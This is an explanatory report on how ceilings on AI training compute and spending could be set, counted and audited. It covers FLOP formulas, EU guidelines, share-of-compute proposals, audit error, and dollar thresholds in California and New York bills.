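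Another reader thought that 1e20 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in about 27 hours, might be enough to build a superintelligence. No government could enforce a ceiling that low, so the reader wanted a plan that did not depend on one. If this is right, it hardly matters whether the ceiling is 1e24 or 1e27. But building a superintelligence with so little compute would require an extraordinary improvement in methods, since GPT-4 took about 200,000 times as much.

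Enforcement is a problem for low ceilings even on less extreme assumptions. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that governments could detect most data centres with at least 10,000 H100s, as long as the owners don't hide them, but that smaller ones are much harder to find. At 40% of top speed, 10,000 H100s would reach 1e24 FLOP in about three days and 1e27 in about eight years. MIRI accepts that larger runs are easier to notice but says it gave this little weight. Its ceiling leaves more room for error about what is dangerous but makes cheating easier.

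### Ceilings on a share of compute

The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and policy scenarios for advanced AI, wants to limit how companies divide their compute. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development. A week later, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) set out four options for US regulation.

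The simplest option is a temporary pause, which a government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. Under the second option, a company would have to use, for example, at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. Together, these minimums would limit everything else, including any secret work on more capable models, to 5%.

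Publication is supposed to solve the problem of telling safety research from capabilities research, because auditors would only have to check whether the company had published its code and results, not judge what each project was for. A company could still count capabilities research toward the 25%, but its rivals could read it. The government would measure how capable the models were becoming and adjust the two minimums.

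The remaining two options limit the use of new models and the level of risk, rather than compute. One would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. The other would cap risk, for example at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as estimated by independent assessors. Lifland and colleagues consider the risk limit ideal in principle but hard to carry out competently. They spent most of a week on all the proposals, so figures such as 70% and 25% are illustrations more than recommendations.

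*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) proposes a single ceiling of 15% on the share of a company's compute used for capabilities research, starting in January 2027. Each company would log and classify its computing jobs, and an independent auditor would check the result. Larsen and Dean say they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

Under this proposal, a job counts as capabilities research if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. The ceiling would cover experiments on new methods, preparing training data, the training itself, and the company's own use of AI for any of these. It would also cover the compute used to serve a customer if the company later trains on the output. This broad definition makes it harder for a company to relabel its capabilities research as safety work, but it also puts some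 safety work at a disadvantage. Safety training that also made a model more useful would draw on the same allowance as training in coding, and a company near its limit might well choose the coding.

The think tank IFP proposes a more conditional version. Incentives would move resources from automated AI research to uses such as serving customers and building new applications, but only once that research passed a specified risk threshold.

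### What a share does to revenue

In an example from Larsen and Dean, a company without a ceiling uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. After the shift, it uses 19% for capabilities research, which is still above their proposed ceiling, and 51% to serve customers. The company could therefore handle more than two and a half times as much business with the same chips, if it could find the customers. It could also keep releasing better models, but more slowly.

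A ceiling on runs would also let a company keep serving customers, but it would prevent the company from training better models. Under a ceiling of 1e24, OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra but could not train a successor anywhere near its size. Its competitors would face the same limit, so companies would probably have to compete on price instead of quality. Investors who had paid for new data centres expecting larger models would lose much of what they had paid for. Under a share limit, the same data centres could still earn money from customers.

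The two AI Futures proposals would affect a company with few customers differently. The August rule would require a company to use 70% of its compute to serve customers, which a new developer does not yet have, so the rule would need an exemption for start-ups. The November ceiling only restricts what a company may do with most of its chips. A start-up could comply by leaving them idle, although it would then be paying for a lot of hardware it could not use.

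### Why a share does not fix the amount

If a company has 100 units of compute, a 15% ceiling allows 15 units for capabilities research. If its compute triples, the same ceiling allows 45 units. To keep research at 15 units, the government would have to lower the ceiling to 5%.

A 15% ceiling would let a company's research compute grow along with its fleet. The company in Larsen and Dean's example used 64 units for capabilities research before the ceiling. It could use 64 units again once its fleet was about 4.3 times as large, which would take little more than a year at OpenAI's recent growth rate. It would still be doing much less research than it otherwise could, because its research compute would have grown just as fast without the ceiling.

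Limiting a developer to a share of its compute would also allow very large runs. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's compute at 1.7 million H100s, and 15% of that, or 255,000 H100s, could complete about 3e27 FLOP in a year at 40% of top speed. If OpenAI used it all to train one model, the run would use about six times the training compute of Grok 4 and three times the highest ceiling researchers have proposed for a single run. A smaller developer with 10,000 H100s would get 1,500 of them for its research, so the rule would largely preserve the present ranking of companies.

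ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could slow down without losing its lead over China, because each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last. A company that gives up a large share of its compute therefore loses less ground than one might expect. By the same reasoning, a ceiling has to cut research compute severely to slow progress much.

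A government could fix the amount by combining the share with a yearly allowance in FLOP or by lowering the percentage on a schedule. The August proposal comes closest, because the government would adjust the minimums as models improved. That would work only if the government could measure progress reliably and acted on the results before the company's fleet grew again.

### Compute or dollars?

None of these proposals sets a ceiling in dollars, and the sums named in American bills are only thresholds.

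The case for setting the limit in FLOP is mostly practical. MIRI points out that developers can estimate a run's compute before it begins, and that outsiders can check it afterwards by monitoring the chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues also value continuity with laws that already use FLOP. They decided that other technical measures, such as how fast chips can move data, were too complicated and variable to serve as the main limit. Neither group discusses a dollar ceiling at length, perhaps because training compute tracks cost closely.

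The difference between limiting compute and limiting spending matters most in a treaty. Chinese and American developers may pay different prices for chips and electricity, so the same spending limit could allow one side a much larger training run, while a limit of 1e24 FLOP would allow both the same amount of calculation. A compute limit also suits inspectors, who can monitor what a chip is doing but cannot tell from it what its owner paid to use it.

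A dollar ceiling could cover things that a FLOP ceiling misses, above all data and staff. MIRI notes that better data can produce a more capable model with less compute, so a developer at its FLOP limit would have a strong incentive to buy better data. But a dollar ceiling would allow more compute as chip prices fell. MIRI's figure of a million dollars for 1e24 FLOP is based on rental prices from October 2025. If the agreement had set a million-dollar limit instead, and rental prices then halved, developers could train with twice as much compute without exceeding it.

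## How is compute counted against a ceiling?

A ceiling in FLOP is enforceable only if a developer and its regulator can arrive at roughly the same number. Developers estimate the total for a large training run rather than counting each operation. They base the estimate either on the size of the model and its training data or on the chips they used and how long the chips ran.

### Two estimates of one run

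The first method needs the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens in the training data. Tokens are the words and parts of words into which developers split text. In training, the model processes each token to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives:

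training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × 4e11 × 1.5e13 = 3.6e25 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate for Llama 3.1-405B.

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds

The peak is a chip's highest theoretical speed. In practice chips are much slower, because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Suppose the developer of the invented model used 16,000 chips, each with a peak of 1e15 FLOP/s (about that of an Nvidia H100), and they averaged 40% of their peak for 65 days, or 5.6 million seconds. Then 16,000 × 1e15 × 0.4 × 5.6e6 also comes to about 3.6e25 FLOP.

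The share of peak is the hardest of these numbers to check. An outsider may learn how many chips ran and for how long, but not how well the developer used them. In 65 days, the same chips would have performed 2.7e25 FLOP at 30% of peak and 4.5e25 at 50%. Developers often calculate the share by dividing the result of the first formula by what the chips could have done at full speed, in which case the second estimate repeats the first and can't be used to check it.

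A regulator can still usefully check the developer's description of the model against separate records of chip use. If the developer of the example run claimed to have trained on only 5 trillion tokens, the records would imply that its chips had averaged 13% of peak. The regulator could then ask what else the chips had been used for.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how it will apply the AI Act's thresholds, accept both methods. In one worked example, the developer of an image model reported using 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. The Commission assumes the chips ran at 50% of a peak speed of 3e14 FLOP/s, which gives a total of 1.08e23 FLOP. That is just above 1e23, the figure it uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Assuming 40% instead would have given 8.6e22, which is below that figure.

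### Sparse models and lower precision

The factor of 6 applies to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Sparse models use only some of them, so if the invented model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, training would take 6 × 4e10 × 1.5e13 = 3.6e24 FLOP, a tenth of the dense figure.

The European Commission offers the formula only for some dense models, but defines it using the total number of parameters. A developer that mistakenly applied it to the sparse model would overstate the training compute tenfold and place the model above the AI Act's threshold of 1e25 operations. For other designs, the Commission's guidelines give a more general rule, which multiplies the number of passes through the model by the number of operations in each pass.

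A FLOP ceiling therefore gives developers a reason to build sparse models. Under a ceiling of 1e25 FLOP, a developer could not train the dense version of the hypothetical model on all 15 trillion tokens, but could train the sparse version on nearly three times as much text.

The formula also omits the compute used to compare each token with the others in the same text, which grows with the length of the text. The guidelines treat this compute as negligible if the model's parameter count is much larger than one-twelfth of the number of tokens it processes at once. A model with 400 billion parameters would pass this test even if it processed 100 billion tokens at once, far more than any current model does. Almost every model therefore passes, although the omitted compute can be substantial for a developer that trains on very long documents.

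Precision is the number of bits a chip uses for each number. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. If the developer of the dense model switched from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic and still achieved 40% of the 8-bit peak, training would take about 33 days instead of 65, but it would still take 3.6e25 operations. An auditor who estimated the operations from the training time and used the 16-bit peak by mistake would get half that number.

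Under the guidelines, developers count every operation equally, whatever its precision. This rule is simple, and it prevents developers from lowering their totals by using less precise arithmetic. It also gives a FLOP ceiling an advantage over a limit on chips or chip-hours, which allows more computation whenever developers find a way to train at lower precision.

### How long do 16 H100s need for 1e22 FLOP?

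These assumptions also affect the lowest limits that researchers have proposed. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s, the most that anyone could keep unmonitored under MIRI's draft agreement, would reach 1e22 FLOP in about a week. The European Commission puts an H100's peak speed at 9.89e14 FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic. At that speed, 16 of them would take 7.3 days, but no real training run sustains peak speed.

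| Share of peak achieved | 16-bit arithmetic | 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24 days | 12 days |
| 40% | 18 days | 9 days |
| 50% | 15 days | 7 days |
| 100% | 7 days | 4 days |

The claim of about a week is therefore right for a developer that trains with 8-bit numbers and achieves 50% of peak performance. The same run takes two and a half times as long with 16-bit numbers and 40% of peak, and Scher and colleagues' other figure, for 1e24 FLOP, rises from two years to five.

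Assuming the higher chip speed is safer when a government decides how many chips to leave unmonitored, because it needs to know the most compute someone could get from them. The same assumption would be a poor way to judge whether a particular developer had broken the limit, since it would overstate the compute used in an ordinary 16-bit run at 40% of peak by a factor of 2.5.

### Which compute belongs to a model?

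The formulas give the compute of one training run, but a model is usually the product of several runs and much other work. For the AI Act's threshold, the European Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. They may leave out compute that helped only by teaching their researchers something.

| Activity | Does it count under the guidelines? |
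|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly changes the weights | Yes |
| Generating private training data, including data the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights become part of this one | Yes |
| Generating training data that anyone can access | No |
| Testing the model, including for dangerous behaviour | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments with generated data | No |
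| Training a larger model whose outputs this one learns from | No |
| Training helper models, such as those that score answers | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Because of the last item, a developer's report can differ from a measurement taken on the chips. Developers often delete intermediate results to free up memory and recalculate them later. If the example run repeated the whole prediction step, its chips would perform eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. The total would be 4.8e25 FLOP, but the developer would still report 3.6e25.

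The guidelines have no separate rule for failed training runs, so the general rule presumably applies. If the example run failed after 20 days and the developer restarted from scratch, the chips would run for 85 days in total and perform 4.7e25 FLOP. The first 20 days would contribute nothing to the final weights, so the model's total would presumably stay at 3.6e25 FLOP. If the developer instead resumed from weights saved on day 15, the first 15 days would count.

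Exempting exploratory research makes sense for a ceiling on individual models, since the exempted compute doesn't improve any of them. Under a yearly allowance, the exemption would leave a huge gap. For example, it would probably cover much of the compute that OpenAI uses for experiments.

Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. In this form of post-training, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful ones more likely. If the invented model writes 5 trillion tokens of attempts and the developer trains on 1 trillion of them, generating the attempts takes 4e24 FLOP, at about two operations per parameter per token, and training takes another 2.4e24.

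A law that counted only the compute used to update the weights would miss the larger of these amounts. The guidelines probably cover both, because the attempts are private training data. In the European Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and it must count the compute used to generate all 100. The compute used to train the scoring model would not count, even though this kind of training requires that model.

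The exemption for larger "parent" models can change a total even more. It matters in distillation, where a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. If the developer used those 5 trillion tokens to train a new model with 40 billion parameters, the training would take 1.2e24 FLOP. Adding the 4e24 for writing the text gives 5.2e24, about half the AI Act's threshold. The 3.6e25 used to train the parent would not count. If the text were publicly accessible, the total would fall to 1.2e24. The Commission exempts public AI-written data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data.

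According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the invented model, that is 1.2e25 FLOP, which is more than the Act's threshold for an entire model. But anything the original developer adds later remains part of the same model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines. Under a ceiling, a regulator would have to add up all companies' contributions. Otherwise, three companies could each add 1.1e25 FLOP to the invented model and nearly double its compute without any of them crossing the one-third threshold.

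The guidelines also let developers use any method they believe is accurate within 30% of the number they report, as long as they document their assumptions. If a developer reports 3.6e25, the actual figure could therefore be anywhere between 2.5e25 and 4.7e25. An error of this size matters little for a threshold, because at worst a developer starts its paperwork somewhat late. Under a ceiling of 1e26, however, a developer could report 1e26 and have used 1.3e26. To be sure that no run exceeded the ceiling, a legislature would have to limit reported compute to 7.7e25, which would penalize developers whose estimates were accurate.

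These rules are also less firm than a ceiling would need. The guidelines do not bind developers, the Commission plans to revise them as technology changes, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. If the exemptions determined whether a company could train a model at all, a court would probably look at them more closely.

### Counting a model's whole ancestry

One proposal for regulating large training runs would count far more compute than the Commission does. A developer would add up all the compute in a model's history back to September 2021, including that of any earlier model it built on, any model that wrote some of its training data, and the models behind those. The history would end at random starting weights and at data the developer could prove existed before that date. The law would forbid by default any run above a certain total.

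For the distilled model with 40 billion parameters, this would add the parent's 3.6e25 FLOP to the 5.2e24 counted under the European guidelines, making the total about 4.1e25, or eight times as much. A developer could then no longer turn a model near the ceiling into a slightly better successor, because all of the first model's compute would count toward the successor's total.

The same proposal would convert operations into "standard FLOP" according to precision. Its provisional weights for one multiplication are 0.7 with 4-bit numbers, 1.0 with 8-bit, 1.2 with 16-bit and 1.3 with 32-bit. If the same weights applied to additions, the 3.6e25 operations of the dense example would count as 4.3e25 standard FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic and 2.5e25 in 4-bit. The weights are negotiable, and the proposal suggests basing them on training runs that differ only in number format. This is a sensible method,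 but the right weights could change whenever researchers get better at training with low-precision numbers.

Ancestry counting has a more serious problem with data. The internet now contains a great deal of text written by AI models, much of it unlabelled. Under a strict reading, a developer that collects recent web pages would have to include the compute of every model that wrote any of them. It could not do so, because it can't identify all of those models and most of their developers have not published their training compute. The Commission avoided this difficulty by exempting public data, but that created the gap described above. A compromise would be to count a parent model only where the developer deliberately used it. The developer would know when it had done so, and an auditor could check its records.

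Adding up each model's compute, including its ancestors' compute, would also be the wrong way to calculate a company's yearly total. If a company trained ten small models from one parent, the parent's 3.6e25 FLOP would be counted ten times, although the chips performed those operations only once.

### Accounting for a whole company

A ceiling on a company's total compute, or on the share it uses for capabilities research, requires a record of everything the company's chips do. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposed that companies regularly report how they divide their compute and that independent auditors verify the reports. A week later, Larsen and Dean, who also proposed the 15% ceiling on capabilities research, published a detailed procedure.

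The basic unit is the chip-hour. A company can record how long each chip worked on a job without estimating the share of peak or knowing the precision. The example run took about 25 million chip-hours. But the amount of calculation done in a chip-hour varies. If the company's engineers raised the share of peak from 40% to 50%, they would get 25% more FLOP from the same chip-hours, and the company's report would not change.

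FLOP and chip-hour counts differ most for reinforcement learning, because chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training on it. If chips ran at 10% of peak while generating the 5 trillion tokens of attempts, that work would take 11 million chip-hours, compared with 1.7 million for training on the selected attempts at 40% of peak. The whole stage would add 18% to the model's FLOP but about 50% to its chip-hours, so a ceiling in chip-hours would be stricter on reinforcement learning than a ceiling in FLOP.

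#### Logging and converting

Each company would first set up a database of all its computing jobs. Each entry would record who started the job, when it ran, which type of chip it used and for how many hours. For research jobs, the entry would also include the code and datasets. For jobs that run a finished model, the entry would record which model ran, how many tokens it processed and whether the output feeds into training. The company would also keep a transcript, unless it had agreed not to retain the customer's data. Entries would link to related jobs, so that an auditor could trace an experiment started by an AI agent to whatever started the agent.

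The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours. Suppose it uses 40,000 chips of a new type for capabilities research and 400,000 H100s for everything else. If a new chip counts as 1.5 H100s, capabilities research takes 13% of the company's compute. If it counts as two, the figure is 17%. Whether the company exceeds a 15% ceiling would therefore depend on a technical judgement about the conversion rate.

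Advertised speeds may not be enough to compare chips. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that FLOP/s figures measure theoretical rather than actual performance, and are becoming less comparable as chip designs diverge. A chip may be excellent at running models for customers and mediocre at training them, so a single conversion ratio will be wrong for one of the two uses. Larsen and Dean propose that companies publish their ratios, which would at least let outsiders notice if a company valued its research chips unusually low.

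#### Classifying the work

Next, the company would use AI systems and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Larsen and Dean define capabilities research broadly and would include the experiments that the European guidelines leave out. They admit that the category has many edge cases and no crisp definition, but they think the exact line isn't very important as long as a company can't make its models much more capable with compute it has labelled as something else.

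That proviso is hard to meet, because much research serves both safety and capabilities and the company knows far more about its own work than a regulator does. Lifland and colleagues consider an alternative to sorting projects, in which auditors estimate how much a company's models would gain from the findings of its safety research. The government would then adjust the minimum amount of safety compute based on these gains. This forecast would be more realistic than a yes-or-no decision about each project, but it would give the company more to dispute.

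The company would also estimate how much of its compute was idle, including spare chips, chips under repair and new chips not yet in use. Counting these chips in the total raises the amount of compute that a percentage ceiling allows. In Larsen and Dean's example, 7% of the compute is idle, so a ceiling of 15% of all compute would allow 16% of the compute in use. If a company could count chips it had bought and never switched on, it could raise its research allowance by buying more of them.

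#### Publishing the result

For the example company that Larsen and Dean describe, the full disclosure before any ceiling would look like this:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the output later used for training | 2% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

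The 2% counts towards capabilities, which brings that total to 66%. This company would have to cut its capabilities work by more than three quarters to meet a 15% ceiling.

Companies might publish such figures every two weeks. Larsen and Dean also want each report to explain the method, estimate the error rate and list any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. Each report would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. Random selection would make it risky to misclassify a large capabilities project. A misclassified project that made up a tenth of the compute being sampled would have about a 4% chance of escaping 30 independent draws, while one that made up 1% would have about a three in four chance.

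The reports could begin as part of the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires from large developers. Larsen and Dean want to move them later into financial disclosures or a regulation with serious penalties. They expect that chief executives and boards would then check the numbers more carefully themselves to avoid making false statements.

### How accurate would an audit be?

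Publication alone would probably not be enough. Chaudhury, in *From Claim to Check*, examined 61 claims about model performance, safety and reliability in public documents from 12 AI developers, and could directly verify only 21% of them from the information released with them. There is no obvious reason why claims about compute would be easier for outsiders to check, since the evidence would be in a private database.

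According to Lifland, an auditor would have to establish that the company uses the compute in its records as it claims, and that it has no other compute. Access to the database helps only with the first. For the second, the auditor would need an independent list of the company's chips, including those it rents. Since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware, the cloud companies' records would be an obvious place to start.

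Lifland and colleagues suggest giving auditors nearly the same access as privileged employees. They also think that interviewing whistleblowers and protecting them legally might be sufficient if the penalties were harsh enough. Executives could deceive the auditor, or employees could hide something from the executives. An honest company could also accumulate errors, because its staff would have a reason to choose the more convenient category in each doubtful case.

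Larsen and Dean consider their basic procedure too weak to verify a slowdown, since a real limit would give companies a strong incentive to evade it. They argue that additional measures could keep the error to about 6% even then. This figure is an estimate based on their reasoning about how well those measures would work, since companies would still have to build the auditing system.

The figure "~6%" is ambiguous. It could mean six percentage points, so that up to 6% of all the company's compute is in the wrong category or missing. A company that reported 15% for capabilities research could then be using 21%, which is 40% more than the ceiling allows. If it means 6% of the reported amount, the company could be using at most about 16%.

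| | Six percentage points | 6% of the reported amount |
|---|---|---|
| Highest true share behind a report of 15% | 21% | 15.9% |
| Excess for a company with 1.7 million H100s | 102,000 H100s | 15,300 H100s |
| What the excess could compute in a year at 40% of peak | 1.3e27 FLOP | 1.9e26 FLOP |

The company in the table is as large as OpenAI was at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. The error alone would allow a run with more than twice Grok 4's estimated training compute on the first reading, and somewhat less than half on the second.

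The first reading fits the purpose of the audit better, because compute that a company hides or mislabels could come from any part of its fleet, and the amount need not depend on the size of the reported research budget. A regulator that wanted to be certain that companies stayed below 15% would then have to require them to report no more than 9%. Honest companies would lose two fifths of their allowance to guard against cheating by others. Under the August proposal by Lifland and colleagues, which would leave only 5% for work outside customer service and published safety research, an error of six points would be larger than the allowance itself.

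Even so, an audit of this quality would show that a company had made a major change. Cutting capabilities work from 66% to 15% would move 51% of a company's compute, far more than the audit's six-point error. The audit would be much less useful for enforcing a ceiling on a single run. The example run of 3.6e25 FLOP, well above the EU's threshold and the Sanders–Casar limit, occupied 16,000 chips. That is 1.6% of the fleet in a company with a million H100s, so three such runs could take place at the same time and still fall within the six-point error.

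## How is spending counted against a ceiling?

The same training run can cost very different amounts depending on the price of chips. This complicates a ceiling in dollars, which otherwise looks easier to apply than one in FLOP because companies already keep accounts. The example run of 16,000 chips for 65 days took about 25 million chip-hours and performed 3.6e25 FLOP. If the developer rents the chips at $2 an hour, the run costs about $50 million, and at $4 an hour, about $100 million. A ceiling of $75 million would permit the run at the lower price and forbid it at the higher one.

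### Rent, purchase or electricity?

A developer that owns its chips pays no rent. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 16,000 H100s would cost about $500 million, not counting the building and the network. A rule could charge the full price to the first model trained on the chips, but every later model would look almost free. Accountants normally spread the price of equipment over its useful life. If that is four years, a 65-day training run would be charged 4.4% of the price, or $22 million. The developer might argue that it would have bought the chips anyway, so the run cost it only the electricity.

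| What the rule counts | Assumption | Cost of the example run | Under a $75 million ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent, low price | $2 per chip-hour | $50 million | Allowed |
| Rent, high price | $4 per chip-hour | $100 million | Forbidden |
| Full purchase price | $31,250 per chip | $500 million | Forbidden |
| Purchase price spread over four years | Same price, chips in constant use | $22 million | Allowed |
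| Electricity only | 1.4 kilowatts per chip with cooling, 8 cents per kilowatt-hour | $3 million | Allowed |

A rule that counted only electricity would hardly limit anyone, since $75 million would pay for about 27 such runs, or nearly 1e27 FLOP. Spreading the chips' purchase price over their life is more sensible, but the result depends on how long the company says they will last. The example run costs $30 million if the company says three years and $15 million if it says six. After that period the chips cost nothing on paper, so a company with a large stock of old but working chips could train on them for little more than the price of power.

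### The cost tests in California and New York

Lawmakers in both states avoided these problems by pricing compute at rental rates for all developers, including those that own their chips. SB 1047, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have priced a developer's compute at "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training". The bill would have covered a model only if it passed the compute threshold and this cost exceeded $100 million, or $10 million for fine-tuning a model that was already covered.

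The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, similarly measured compute cost using "average published market prices of cloud compute in the United States" and counted only the final training run (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). A model counted as a frontier model if it exceeded both 1e26 FLOP and $100 million, but the threshold for a model distilled from one of these was $5 million. The act's $100 million test for developers applied to their total compute costs across all the frontier models they had trained.

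A common price list treats companies equally by assigning the same cost to the same training run, even if one developer negotiates a discount and another builds its own data centre. But that cost is the amount of compute multiplied by a market price, rather than what either company spent. A ceiling based on it would therefore be a compute ceiling that changed with market prices.

The definitions also do not specify whether to average over cloud providers, types of chip or lengths of contract, and a customer who reserves chips for years usually pays much less than one who rents them for a day. Both texts let the developer make its own reasonable assessment. The blog post *SB 1047 is weakened* notes that a developer would have to know the market price of compute to know exactly where the threshold was, but says companies that go right up to it deserve little sympathy. That is fair when crossing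 the threshold only means more safety paperwork. If crossing it made the run illegal, a developer would have a strong incentive to assess the price at $2 rather than $4, so a regulator would need to publish an official price.

Under SB 1047, the choice of price would also have affected the fines. According to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill, penalties could have reached 10% of a model's compute cost for a first offence and 30% for repeat offences. A developer that halved its estimate of that cost would therefore have halved its maximum fine.

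New York's total had another gap, because it included only frontier models. At roughly $1 million per 1e24 FLOP, training ten models of 9e25 FLOP each would cost $900 million. None of them would reach 1e26 FLOP, so the developer's total would be zero.

### Which year's prices?

SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act both used prices from the start of training, so a developer can calculate the counted cost before it commits to a run. But a fixed sum buys more compute as prices fall. At $2 per chip-hour, $75 million pays for 37.5 million chip-hours, or 5.4e25 FLOP in a run like the example. If the price of compute falls by 30% a year, the same ceiling allows about 2.9 times as much compute after three years.

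| Years after the law passes | Price of an H100-hour's worth of compute | Compute allowed by $75 million | Ceiling that would still allow only 5.4e25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.00 | 5.4e25 FLOP | $75 million |
| 1 | $1.40 | 7.7e25 FLOP | $53 million |
| 2 | $0.98 | 1.1e26 FLOP | $37 million |
| 3 | $0.69 | 1.6e26 FLOP | $26 million |

A 30% annual fall in the price of compute is somewhat faster than the long-run trend. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the performance AI chips offer per dollar improves by about 30% a year, which means that the price of a given amount of computation falls by about 23% a year. At that rate, a fixed budget buys 2.2 times as much compute after three years. The estimate is for buying chips, and rents can rise for months when chips are scarce. A training run that was legal in January could therefore exceed the ceiling by June.

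Adjusting the sum for general inflation makes the problem worse. SB 1047 would have raised its dollar figures every year in line with California's consumer prices. With inflation of 3%, a $75 million ceiling would grow to $82 million in three years and allow 3.2 times the original compute, compared with 2.9 times if the ceiling were not adjusted. Defence statutes contain similar adjustments, but fighter aircraft, unlike compute, do not get much cheaper every year.

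SB 1047 was meant to loosen in this way. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that critics had complained that a threshold of 1e26 FLOP would cover more and more ordinary models as compute became cheaper. The cost test was meant to prevent that. If prices fell 30% a year for three years, a 1e26 FLOP run that had cost $100 million would cost $34 million, and the bill would no longer apply to it. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute figures but not the dollar figures, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*. A fixed dollar figure suits a threshold meant to follow the frontier, but a ceiling is meant to hold the frontier back, so its dollar figure would have to fall as compute became cheaper.

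A legislature could instead require developers to use the prices of one fixed year, such as 2026, indefinitely. The ceiling would then stay the same, but each dollar would correspond to a fixed number of operations, so the limit would be equivalent to one written in FLOP.

Even a ceiling that loosens would be strict by recent standards. At fivefold growth a year, frontier training compute would increase 125-fold in three years, but the ceiling would allow only a 2.9-fold increase.

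### Staff, data and failed experiments

Suppose the example run fails after 20 days and the developer starts again. At $2 an hour, the lost time costs $15 million and brings the total to $65 million. If the developer also pays $15 million for licensed text and human ratings, it has spent $80 million and exceeded the ceiling. New York's original definition would still put the cost at $50 million because it counts only the final run.

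*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues for the broader count, including data preparation, discarded versions of the model and any larger "teacher" model that helped to train it, because developers would otherwise move as much work as possible into whatever the law exempts. Free resources from other people would not count, since a developer often can't find out what they cost. But a developer would have to count the cost of a resource it had itself released recently, perhaps within six months. Otherwise, a company could publish a half-finished model and then continue training it without counting the cost of the first half.

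They would also exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing images of child abuse from the training data or testing whether a model helps people build weapons. The exemption matters more under a ceiling than under a threshold, because spending on testing would otherwise reduce the amount a developer could spend on training. The developer would have to justify each exemption in an itemised report that auditors could check.

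As an example of narrow accounting, Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a reported cost of less than $6 million. DeepSeek calculated this figure from about 2.8 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, and said that it excluded earlier research and experiments. Casper and colleagues object mainly that the figure leaves out the teacher model, DeepSeek-R1. The experiments and the researchers' pay are probably larger omissions, because DeepSeek later put the extra training that turned V3's base model into the published version of R1 at only $294,000.

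Casper and colleagues leave out pay, too, because their definition of development excludes human labour. A practical reason to exclude it is that AI researchers receive much of their pay in company shares, so a rise in the share price could push a developer over its ceiling without any additional training. But a developer that had reached its compute limit could still hire better researchers, who might get more out of the same chips. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample legal text would count staff pay, since it covers all spending on general-purpose AI research and development. It would apply to any company that spent more than $1 billion on this in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one.

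If a ceiling applies to a company's total yearly spending, nobody needs to decide which model an experiment belongs to. The company would still have to separate AI research from its other work, which is easy for Anthropic but much harder for Google, where the same engineers may improve both a search engine and a language model.

Developers can also spend more money to use less compute, or the reverse. Generating text with an AI model costs less than paying people to write it, but uses far more compute. A developer under a dollar ceiling would therefore generate more text with AI, while a FLOP ceiling gives developers an incentive to buy data. For this reason, Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would trigger a law's requirements. The same argument supports using two ceilings together.

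### What frontier models have cost

Published figures for the cost of training GPT-4 vary widely with how the cost is counted. In 2024, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI and Stanford estimated that the training run cost about $40 million, counting electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run. They estimated that buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million. Stanford's 2024 AI Index used cloud rental prices and estimated $78 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, without saying what this included. Of these four figures, only the $40 million estimate would have put GPT-4 under a $75 million ceiling.

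Cottier and colleagues also estimated full development costs for several models, including researchers' pay and equity. Staff costs made up 29% to 49% of the total, and energy only 2% to 6%. The cost of hardware and energy for the most expensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, even though compute was getting cheaper. If this continued, the largest run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

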